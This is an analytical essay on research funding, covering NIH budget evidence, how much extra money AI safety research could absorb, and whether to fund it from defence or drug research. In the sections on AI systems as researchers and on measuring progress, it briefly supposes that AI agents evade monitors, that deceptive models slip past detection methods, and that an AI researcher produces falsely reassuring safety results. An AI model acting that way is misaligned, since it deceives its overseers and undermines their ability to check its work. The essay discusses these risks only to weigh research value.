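Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that doubling the NIH budget increased research output. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the growth was steady, with no jump when the money arrived. The Scientist's *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?* describes searches for papers using words such as "neuron" and "DNA", which also showed no jump during the doubling and no fall after 2003.

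McNally (2012), in *2012 American Society for Clinical Investigation Presidential Address*, claims instead that the doubling effectively doubled scientific output. Her evidence is the rising number of papers in a medical database that match the words "cancer" and "cardiovascular". This count includes papers from other countries and would probably have risen without the doubling, so it is weaker evidence than the American trend. β would be at least 1 if she were right, and close to zero if the number of papers would have grown just as much without the doubling.

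Paper counts are a crude measure, however, and may not reflect an improvement in quality. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the extra money. Lauer analysed 2.2 million NIH-funded papers and found that the number on basic science did rise after the doubling, though more slowly than the number focused on people. Some of these papers might have appeared anyway with other funding.

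Early assessments may also have been made before the benefits appeared. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that valuable patents increased mainly seven to 13 years after a rise in civilian research funding. Sampat co-wrote Azoulay's research, which found that NIH grants lead to patents. Sampat's *Doubling Down* nevertheless calls the effects of the doubling mixed and recommends that any future increase include money for experiments on what works.

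Other comparisons of winners and losers have been less encouraging than the patent study. Freeman and Van Reenen cite Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed out. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though a larger one for younger scientists. One possible reason is that the losers found money elsewhere. *Spending Wisely* (2010) avoids this problem by measuring what universities spend on research instead of which grants they win.

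#### The cost of growing quickly

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that the NIH would have achieved more by growing gradually. Expanding a laboratory means hiring staff, buying equipment and interrupting existing work, and they assume that opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. For example, if disruption rises with the square of the number opened in a year, opening ten in one year causes 100 units of disruption, while opening two a year for five years causes 20.

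They recommend that governments choose a long-run level of research relative to national income and move towards it steadily. Young scientists would benefit most, because they train during a boom and then look for jobs after it ends.

### Why each research dollar buys less than it used to

In many fields, output per unit of research has been falling for decades. Charles Jones, who modelled how much to spend on AI risk, studied this decline with Bloom, Van Reenen and Webb in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the growth of the American economy and of particular technologies with the amount of research that went into it. They measured research by dividing spending on it by the pay of skilled workers, so that higher salaries alone would not count as more research.

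"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity across the American economy had halved about every 13 years. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The equivalent trend in drug research is Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. DiMasi's estimates of the cost of a new drug rose at a similar pace, doubling about every ten years between his 1991 and 2016 studies.

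Some of this has causes other than worse science. A new blood pressure drug has to compete with cheap older pills that already work well. Scannell and colleagues compare this to having to write better songs than the Beatles'. Regulators also demand more evidence than they did in 1950.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for new drugs partly recovered after about 2007, but recent figures show little further improvement. Deloitte's estimate of the cost per drug rose by 20% between 2024 and 2025, while trial success rates and development times did not improve.

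A falling average return on spending does not reveal β, so it does not show that extra money achieves almost nothing. Suppose spending on drug research rises 80-fold while the number of new drugs each year stays the same. One explanation is that β is zero and the extra money was wasted. Another is that β is 0.44, so the money alone would have raised output about sevenfold, but A fell to a seventh of its old level because the remaining problems were harder. In that case, there would have been only a seventh as many new drugs without the extra money.

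The patent study is better than a long-run trend for distinguishing between these explanations because it compares research areas in the same years. If medical research was getting harder overall, this affected areas both with and without a windfall.

Civilian research can also have high returns even if each discovery takes more people than it used to. A discovery that makes every business 0.1% more productive is worth twice as much in an economy twice as large, so society can still gain from paying for more research.

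### The elasticities these studies support

| Evidence | What the estimate measures | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Windfalls in NIH funding | Company patents | 0.44, or up to 0.8 by other methods |
| Doubling of the NIH budget | American biomedical papers in the first few years | Close to 0, from simple counts |
| Government-funded research in OECD countries | Companies' own research spending | About 0.5 |
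| US civilian research | Business productivity | 0.11 |
| US defence research | Business productivity | −0.22 to 0.39 |

Only the two NIH rows measure research output as the formula defines it, and they appear to conflict, most likely because the increases differed in size and speed. A small windfall can fund a good proposal from a team that is ready to start, while a rapid doubling has to pay for recruitment, higher salaries and disruption. The two rows also measure different outputs over different periods.

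For medical research that grows gradually, a reasonable range for the elasticity is 0.4 to 0.8, which means that doubling the budget would produce between 32% and 74% more research. For a rapid expansion, the elasticity over the first few years could be anywhere from zero to 0.4, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of the shortfall later disappears. None of the evidence strongly supports an elasticity above 1.

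The studies do not support even a rough range for the military results of extra defence research funding. Economists can measure the civilian patents and productivity gains that follow a defence budget, but they have no comparable measure of how much safer the spending made a country.

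## How much more money AI safety research could use

AI safety is a far smaller and younger field than medicine, so what it could do with extra money depends heavily on how fast it can grow. A field's absorptive capacity is how much extra money it can spend well within a given time. Shortages of six things could limit it in AI safety: trained researchers, people to supervise them, computing power, access to the strongest AI models, grantmakers' time, and problems ready to be worked on. Money can relieve some of these shortages within weeks, but others take years.

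### Researchers and supervisors

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. The technical field therefore doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year. A curve fitted to his data since 2010 gives annual growth of 21%.

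McAleese's count is rough. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation. He lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, counting only teams that work on safety full-time. One reader noticed that he keeps revising past years' figures upwards and suggested that the current figure could be too low by a similar margin, which would make the true number 50% to 100% higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guesses that the AI companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most.

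A rough estimate of funding per person helps show whether the field was short of money. Documented funding for 2025 was about $650 million, not counting what AI companies pay their own staff. McAleese's figures imply that about 1,000 people worked outside the largest AI companies, so there was about $650,000 per person. That is slightly more than the $600,000 he allows for a safety researcher at the best-paying companies. With twice as many people, there would still have been $325,000 each, which is near the bottom of his range of costs. In 2026 grants are likely to more than triple, while the number of people may grow by a quarter, so much of the new money will have to go to computing, higher salaries or work in later years.

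Many people want to join the field. MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers, or one for every 17 applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the numbers at each stage. After two rounds of screening, 804 people applied to particular mentors, who tested or interviewed 519 of them and ranked 189. If the ranked applicants were the suitable ones, there were 1.5 for each offer, although mentors may have ranked fewer because they knew they had few places.

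Each MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so a much larger intake would require many more mentors or leave each fellow with less attention. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers was holding technical organisations back even where they had money. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations prefer to hire people who need almost no supervision. MATS is hardly neutral, because it raises money for training, but it mainly trains junior researchers, so this finding does not help its case for funding.

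Job advertisements fit the same pattern. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on one day in June. Of these, 46% had senior titles and 6% were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small and leaves out posts that organisations fill through personal contacts.

Managers are scarce too, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. A good research manager need not be a great researcher, so the field could recruit project managers from other industries, but they can find it hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who described joining the field as their most complicated career change. MATS found that employers rely above all on recommendations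 from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, which few outsiders can offer. Some of the shortage may therefore come from how organisations hire, which a larger budget would not fix.

### Computing power and access to models

Computing power is the easiest of the six to buy. MATS gave each fellow in its 12-week summer 2026 programme $15,000 to live on and $12,000 for computing. For the programme that starts in January 2027, MATS (2026) offers $6,400 a month to live on and up to $16,000 a month for computing on its technical tracks. The computing allowance has grown from 80% of the stipend to as much as 250%.

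These are still small sums. If all 120 fellows in a cohort used the maximum, their computing would cost about $5 million. Anthropic has also said that safety research usually needs much less computing than training an advanced model, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

Access to models is harder to buy than computing power. A non-profit can rent chips, but it needs a company's permission to study an unreleased model or the internal workings of a commercial one. People interviewed by MATS also described work that researchers can do only inside a leading AI company, such as making a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at programming.

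AI companies have started to give some outsiders access. In *The Alignment Project*, the UK's AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reports that a month later the company gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Donors can pay such evaluators' salaries, but the company decides how many to admit unless a law requires it to admit more.

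### Grantmakers and projects

Someone also has to choose what to fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) estimates that one new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, where he works, would direct more than $30 million in the first year and possibly more than $100 million. He writes that without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

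The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations, including MATS and METR, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient did not give them the money. Muehlhauser suggested that an organisation might want to depend less on Coefficient, might have received a grant recently, or might be waiting for a grantmaker to have time. Its plans for the money might also be useful but fall short of the return Coefficient expects from a grant. How much money the field can absorb therefore depends partly on the funder's standards. If Alexander is right about the five organisations, a less demanding donor could give away $50 million almost at once.

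Another reader doubted that the field had too few grantmakers, since 50 grantmakers for an estimated 1,400 people is one for every 28. A Coefficient employee replied that the comparison should use the number of people who could be working in the field if funded. Coefficient's grantmakers also look for founders and help them start organisations, which takes much longer than renewing a grant.

Coefficient has nonetheless sped up its grantmaking. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building the field, slightly more than in all of 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI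 safety. It will take years to find out whether decisions made this quickly are as good as slower ones.

Applications to British grant programmes give some idea of how many projects are seeking money. The Alignment Project, an international fund run by UK AISI, received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is at least 13 applications per grant. UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that an earlier programme, on risks to infrastructure and other social systems, received more than 300 applications for 20 grants, or at least 15 per grant.

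The Alignment Project's total of about $35 million (£27 million) averages roughly $585,000 per project. At that price, funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about $24 million, and funding all the rejected applications would have cost more than $430 million. Shortlisting is the only evidence of quality among the rejected applications, and reviewers may have had good reasons to reject some of the 41. In February 2026 the UK government still expected a second round, according to its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now thinks a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

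A shortage of research questions seems less serious. AISI has published a list of priority research areas, and Muehlhauser knows of dozens of projects that he thinks someone should start, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies. A different obstacle, according to *What's wrong with grantmaking*, is that applicants usually have to spot a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and offer to run it themselves, although few people are good at all three. The paper recommends that specialists do the first two jobs and then look for someone to do the third.

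### Whether talent or money is the limit

Coefficient is the most prominent proponent of the view that talent is the limit. It writes that the field has "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total by mid-2026, and that the field could eventually receive that much every year. It recommends becoming a grantmaker because there are too few grantmakers to handle the money.

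*We need unhobbled donors* argues that money is still scarce. New donations may be very large, but nobody knows how much will arrive or when, and organisations cannot pay salaries with money they have not yet received. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, outsiders cannot tell whether a small project already has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000. Such projects are often too small for large funders to consider.

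In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving calls total funding too low and offers to show outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants it makes with its main donors' money. That estimate comes from an organisation seeking more donors, and the surge in grants in 2026 may have used up some of those opportunities.

Both sides can be right about different projects. A well-known laboratory may have more money than it can spend on good staff, while an independent researcher gives up for lack of a year's salary. The two sides disagree mainly about projects just below the large funders' standards. More money would help now if those projects would reduce the danger, but if only work led by exceptional people matters, the field has to find or train those people first.

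### Turning money into capacity

Higher pay can attract researchers within months, but it may only move them between employers. Coefficient encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries, and hopes that staff at AI companies will start their own projects. The field gains a researcher when a cybersecurity expert or a mathematician switches to AI safety, but only a new organisation when a company's safety researcher leaves to found a non-profit.

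Training adds people to the field more reliably. The MATS fellowship is moving to three cohorts a year, according to its autumn 2026 announcement, and MATS plans to double its own team, according to *Recruiting Lead* (2026). About 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. But the fellowship lasts only 12 weeks, which is too short to train someone to supervise other researchers.

Suppose the field has 100 supervisors, each supervisor can train two juniors at a time, and half of the juniors can supervise others after three years. The field would have 200 supervisors after three years, 400 after six and about 1,000 after ten. Extra money in the first year cannot speed this up unless it attracts experienced people from elsewhere or lets supervisors spend less time on other work. This is why Coefficient argues that money received today is worth more than money received in two years.

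### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems could do safety research, funders could buy more of it by paying for computing, without waiting for new researchers to be trained. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

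To make this estimate, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents into 378 detailed categories. IT之家 reports that Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another of Anthropic's own Claude models judged how far it was automated. The estimate covers AI R&D in general, so Claude's share of safety research could be higher or lower.

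The effect on speed has been smaller than the 26% might suggest. Anthropic judged in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps to explain why:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not sped up + share sped up ÷ how many times faster it gets)

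If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster, research would be 3.6 times as fast, and people would spend most of their time on the remaining 20%. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

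Scientists in other fields report something similar. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined records of how people use Google's AI with a survey of 637 British and American scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who works 40 hours a week would therefore be doing the same tasks about 1.2 times as fast. But the scientists also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, and many wanted better ways to check what AI produces. As ideas and analysis became quicker to produce, testing and checking became the bottleneck.

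Some of that delay comes from physical experiments, where AI helps less, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. AI safety has an advantage here because researchers can run most of its experiments on computers, but its conclusions may be harder to check than those of other sciences. A method might catch every deceptive model in a test and still miss one that deceives people in a new way. If the AI doing the research has the same flaw it is studying, it might produce falsely reassuring results, so people would have to check its work more carefully than a human colleague's.

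People already review very little of the flagged work in a related task, monitoring AI agents. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of the company's AI agents' work each week for a closer look, and passes only about 50 of them to people.

AI may also make experienced people more valuable. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The interviewees expected demand for junior staff to fall within two to five years. If organisations stop hiring juniors because AI can do their work, they will have fewer supervisors later.

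AI may become good at research judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. So far, though, AI has eased the shortage of people to run experiments much more than the shortage of people to choose and check them. The same tools also speed up capability research, which gives safety researchers less time to finish their work.

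### What counts as progress

The ideal measure of output would be how much a year's research lowers the chance of serious harm from AI, but nobody can observe that directly. A more practical measure is the number of findings and methods that developers adopt and that still work on later, stronger models.

Papers are easy to count, but they are an unreliable measure of progress in AI safety. MATS reports that its 446 fellows have co-written more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. This shows that they finish research and that other people read it, but the papers could accumulate without making any model safer. A paper may describe a weakness that disappears with the next model, and a company's most useful fix may never be published. AI also makes papers much easier to write, so a funder who rewarded them would soon get more papers whether or not the field made progress.

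Measurements from systems in use can also mislead. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 decisions by its AI agents in August 2026. A lower rate next year might mean that the agents behave better, or that they have got better at evading the monitor.

Tests with known answers are more informative. For example, one team could hide 100 flaws in a set of models and ask another team to find them. If the second team found 40 the first time and 70 out of 100 new flaws a year later, that would be progress, provided the new flaws were equally hard to find. Real flaws might still differ from the ones researchers think to plant.

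### A tenfold rise in funding

Suppose documented funding rose from $650 million to $6.5 billion a year. The table shows what would happen to useful research at three values of the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Research output | Cost of each unit of research | What the last dollar adds, compared with the average dollar before the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 5.0 times | 6% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 16% |
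| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 1.6 times | 50% |

No one has measured the elasticity of AI safety research output to funding. Evidence from medical research supports 0.4 to 0.8 for gradual growth and zero to 0.4 for the first few years of a rapid expansion. The figure for AI safety could be lower because the field depends on few supervisors, or higher if AI systems can use computing budgets to produce reliable research.

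A tenfold increase over ten years would require growth of 26% a year, the same rate at which the number of technical researchers grew between 2022 and 2025. The next table compares this gradual growth with a single sudden rise. The table uses an elasticity of 0.5 for gradual growth. For the sudden rise, the elasticity increases steadily from 0.3 to 0.5 by the tenth year, as new people learn to supervise others.

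| | Tenfold in one year | Tenfold over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first three years | $19.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Research in the first three years (one unit = 2025 output) | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Spending over ten years | $65 billion | $28 billion |
| Research over ten years (one unit = 2025 output) | 25 | 20 |

Over the decade, the sudden rise costs more than twice as much as gradual growth and produces about a quarter more research. In the first three years, it costs six times as much and produces two-thirds more. Whether the extra research is worth the money depends mostly on when dangerous AI might arrive. Coefficient is hurrying partly because it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, in which case research finished in the tenth year might come too late. If dangerous AI is decades away, gradual growth is much better value and carries less risk of a slump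 like the one that followed the doubling of the American medical research budget.

The third premise is therefore probably true for steady growth, but much less certain for a sudden tenfold rise. Funders can also increase spending faster in some areas than in others. They could buy computing and support the best shortlisted projects immediately, while promising several years of funding for training so that people who join during the expansion still have jobs when it slows.

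## Moving money from defence or drug research

Even if AI safety research could use more money well, the money could come from sources other than defence or drug research, such as new taxes or a levy on AI companies. Moving money from either field means losing whatever that field would have achieved with it. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on the alternatives.

### Who can move the money

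Congress can cut the Pentagon's research budget and spend the money elsewhere. It can also redirect public money for medical research, such as the budget of the National Institutes of Health. But companies spend $165 billion a year on drug research, and Congress can influence that spending only through taxes or subsidies.

Even public money is hard to move. Congress divides most of the yearly budgets of federal agencies among 12 bills, each with its own limit. One bill funds both the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, which runs the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists $81.1 billion for that bill. Medical research is funded through another bill, which has a total of $209.9 billion in ordinary funding, according to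 the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. Cancelling a weapons project frees money for other items in the defence bill, but it helps civilian science only if congressional leaders also lower the defence bill's limit and raise the limit on another bill.

The House of Representatives' 2027 appropriations bills would instead raise defence spending by $234 billion and cut domestic programmes by almost $13 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who oppose the bills. The American Action Forum, a think tank, also describes defence spending rising and other spending falling in *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*, and doubts that the Senate will accept the House bills unchanged.

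### What 1% of military research would pay for

The Pentagon spent $143.3 billion on research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) in 2025, so 1% is about $1.4 billion. That is 2.5 times the $566 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety that year. Adding it to the roughly $650 million of documented funding would have more than tripled the field's budget. Research output would have risen by about 80% if its elasticity with respect to funding were 0.5, or by about 40% if it were 0.3, which is more likely in a rapid expansion.

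What the military would lose depends on which budget lines supply the money.

| Source | 2025 spending ($ billion) | Share needed to supply $1.4 billion | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 2.7 | 53% | University science, some of it useful to civilians |
| Applied research | 6.2 | 23% | Early work on future equipment |
| Prototypes | 35.7 | 4% | Some new designs, including ones that might have failed |
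| Upgrades to existing systems | 51.4 | 3% | Slower improvements to equipment in service |
| Secret programmes, which overlap with the stages above | 35.3 | 4% | Unknown to the public |
| All RDT&E equally | 143.3 | 1% | A small delay or cut in most programmes |

Basic research is the worst source for the money, because the transfer would take half its budget and other scientists can build on its results. Cutting every stage by the same percentage would take only $27 million from basic research and more than $500 million from upgrades.

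The 2027 bills contain several large items that could supply the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $2.9 billion for research and testing on the F-35 fighter. Taking $1.4 billion would use 15% of the Golden Dome money or about half of the F-35 money. The F-35 plan adds $834 million to upgrade the engine, the power and cooling system, and the aircraft's other equipment and software. Dropping all three upgrades would free more than half of the $1.4 billion, but pilots would fly older versions of the aircraft for longer.

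Congress could also slow the budget's growth instead of cutting it. The House bill gives RDT&E $221 billion, $75.1 billion more than the 2026 appropriation. Much of that increase replaces money that a separate 2025 law supplied for 2026. With that money included, the 2026 total is $210.4 billion, so the increase is about $11 billion. Funding AI safety would take 13% of that increase.

Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money it provided, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. If that applies to the full $156.2 billion, about $78 billion remained uncommitted. Congress could take back $1.4 billion of it, but uncommitted money usually has a planned use, and this source would run out.

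### The dispute over military research

In the United Nations' *The Security We Need* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues for lower military spending. He argues that arms build-ups often make countries less safe. When one country in a tense region spends more, its neighbours tend to do the same, leaving too little money and trust for diplomacy. He also blames arms companies, whose lobbying helps keep large programmes going beyond strategic need. In the United Nations' *Record military spending threatens global peace and development, new UN report warns* (2025), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, calls for security that "safeguards people, not just borders".

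Guterres accepts that states must protect their citizens and that military spending can help when a threat is real. One of his examples is the Dominican Republic, which raised its military budget three years in a row because of the crisis in neighbouring Haiti.

American supporters of higher defence spending think the country already faces a real threat. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as increasingly aligned adversaries, and warns that American operations in 2026 showed that munitions stocks were too small. It wants to deter those countries, and notes that its record budget would still be only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average. Ken Calvert, who leads the House's work on the defence bill, argues in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) that recent conflicts have shown a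 pressing need for weapons and technology. On this view, a country that cuts research while its rivals do not may discover what it lacks only in the next war, when it is too late to develop it.

Defenders of military research also point to civilian spin-offs such as satellite navigation and the early internet. Guterres accepts both examples but argues that technology now moves mainly from civilian to military use, as with drones, cybersecurity and AI. Economic studies of defence research's civilian benefits are inconclusive.

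Both sides are mostly arguing about sums much larger than the $1.4 billion, which is about 0.15% of American military spending. The Senate committee's case for more munitions is little help in judging whether a particular research project deters anyone. Guterres points to budgets and insecurity rising together, but this does not prove that the budgets caused the insecurity, because countries that expect a war spend more on preparing for it.

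Someone persuaded by Guterres might also prefer to spend the savings on something other than AI safety, such as ending hunger by 2030, which his report estimates would cost an extra $93 billion a year.

Military research and AI safety research can be roughly compared by how much each must reduce the risk of a disaster to pay for itself. If a major war would cost the United States $5 trillion, $1.4 billion of military research would pay for itself by lowering the chance of that war by about one in 3,500. If each life is valued at $10 million, the same spending on AI safety research would pay for itself by lowering the chance that all Americans die by about one in 2.4 million. The required reduction is much smaller for AI safety because the loss would be far greater, but nobody has measured whether either kind of research would reduce the risk by that much.

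If rivals cut their research at the same time, none would need to fear falling behind. Governments discussed joint cuts in military budgets at the UN during the 1980s, but Western states and the Soviet Union could not agree whether verification should come before or after the cuts. Cuts in research would be especially hard to verify, because its results are harder to count than missiles.

### The cost in health

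Taking $1.4 billion from the NIH would cut its 2026 budget by 2.9%. That equals about 1,660 of the agency's 56,600 grants at its average spending per grant. Azoulay and colleagues' main estimate implies that companies would obtain about 390 fewer patents, though the margin of error runs from almost none to about 760 fewer.

A supporter of the transfer could reply that medical research already receives enough money to fund its best projects, and that the rapid doubling of the NIH's budget produced no clear jump in published papers. Medical charities point to past successes. Wayne Frederick, interim head of the American Cancer Society, told The Cancer Letter (2025) that every major medical breakthrough of the past 50 years goes back to investment in the NIH. His claim is about the value of the whole programme, so it does not show what the next 1,660 grants would achieve. The patent evidence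 is more relevant and suggests that those grants would produce some benefit.

Taxing drug companies would have a less predictable effect, because they might respond by cutting research, dividends or advertising. If they cut research by the full $1.4 billion, it would fall by 0.9%. At about $1.8 billion in cash per approved drug, that would mean 0.8 fewer new drugs a year. If the marginal return is 44% of the average, as in the patent study, the loss would be about one new drug every three years. The lost drug could be another blood pressure pill that patients might barely miss, or the first treatment for a fatal disease.

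Congress has shown little interest in cutting medical research. The House's 2027 bills would reduce non-defence spending overall but give the NIH an extra $100 million, according to the Clinical Research Forum.

### New taxes and a levy on AI companies

$1.4 billion a year is about $4.20 for each of 340 million Americans. Taxes also discourage some work and investment. If that loss added 50 cents to the cost of every dollar raised, the total would be about $6.30 each, far below the $100 a year that Jones's simpler calculation could justify.

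A levy on AI companies would place the cost on the businesses that create the risk. A charge of 0.5% on 2025 private investment in American AI would raise the same $1.4 billion, as would a 5% charge on the $28 billion that Anthropic alone may spend on computing in 2026.

| Source of $1.4 billion a year | Size of the contribution | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | 1% of 2025 RDT&E | Delayed or cancelled weapons work |
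| NIH | 2.9% of its 2026 budget | About 1,660 research grants |
| General taxes | $4.20 per American | Less private spending |
| Levy on AI investment | 0.5% of 2025 private investment | Higher prices or slower growth in AI |

Prominent supporters of taxing AI mostly want the revenue to go to workers. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and would use part of the revenue to help people who lose their jobs to AI, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans a stake in the companies. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income. AI safety funding would have to compete with these uses for the revenue.

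Lawmakers would also have to decide what to tax. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes Senator Mark Kelly's proposal that AI companies pay into a fund for workers. The proposal doesn't specify the amount or whether the payment would be a tax. A charge on computing would apply to safety experiments as well as new products, unless the law exempted the experiments. Taking shares in AI companies, as Sanders proposes, would give the public a financial interest in the companies' growth, and perhaps a reason to oppose safety rules that slow it.

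Taxes can change what companies do as well as raise money. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue that tax policy could become a powerful tool for developing safer AI. For example, a company might pay less tax if it did more safety research, though it would then also have a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

### After the Cold War

The end of the Cold War gave the United States an unusual chance to move money from military to civilian research. Federal defence R&D fell by 14.4% between 1992 and 1996 after inflation, according to the National Research Council's *Trends in Federal Support of Research and Graduate Education* (2001). Total federal R&D also fell, by 9.2%, so civilian research does not seem to have gained.

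A 14.4% cut in defence research would account for the whole 9.2% fall in the total only if defence had made up 64% of the total. The Congressional Research Service (2004) puts defence at about half of federal R&D in the 1990s, down from a larger share in the 1980s. If defence's share in 1992 was 50%, civilian research must have fallen by 4%, and if it was 60%, by 1.4%.

Civilian research still took a larger share of the federal total, simply because defence research fell faster. Recent OECD figures show the opposite shift.

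According to Guterres's report, so little money moved because governments in the 1990s cut military spending mainly to reduce their deficits and had not agreed to spend the savings on anything else. Federal spending on health research did grow, but it had been growing since the 1980s, when defence still dominated the research budget.

Companies paid for most of the growth in American research. Brookings reports that total R&D rose by more than 36% after inflation between 1989 and 1999, and industry's share of the funding rose from about 50% in 1987 to more than 68% in 1999. ITIF, a think tank that favours more public research, calculates in *Dwindling Federal Support for R&D* (2018) that federal support fell as a share of GDP in 21 of the 27 years after 1990.

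A campaign to cut military research could therefore succeed without producing any money for AI safety. To avoid this, Congress would have to agree on the cut and the new spending together.

### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

Some programmes from the same period redirected scientists instead of budgets. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists were short of money, and Western governments feared the scientists would sell their knowledge. The Pentagon's main response was Cooperative Threat Reduction, which began in 1992 to help former Soviet states destroy weapons. Related programmes paid the scientists to do civilian research.

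The International Science and Technology Center had given some salary support to about 12,500 scientists and engineers by March 1996, according to the National Academies. A committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 people who now earned enough from non-military research to stay where they were. The National Academies judged that the centre had made scientists less likely to sell their knowledge, but could not save Russian science by itself.

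A similar programme at the US Department of Energy had a more mixed record. It had received $114 million by 1998, according to a table in then-Senator Biden's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union*. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 63% of the programme's spending had stayed in the United States, where it supported the department's own laboratories. Some of the scientists had continued to help weapons programmes, according to Internet Scout's summary of the audit.

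GAO examined the programme again in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). According to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008), about 15% of the scientists in the cases GAO reviewed were born in 1970 or later, so they were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The programme kept spending money after it began to run short of the people it was meant to help.

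AI safety funders could face the same problem if they paid weapons laboratories to switch to AI safety, because a laboratory can relabel existing work more easily than it can retrain its staff. American weapons engineers would also cost more to hire than former Soviet scientists did, because they work in a growing industry. The Soviet scientists accepted small grants because their government had stopped paying them properly.

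The Pentagon still runs Cooperative Threat Reduction, but the House bill would cut its budget by 22% in 2027, to $221 million.

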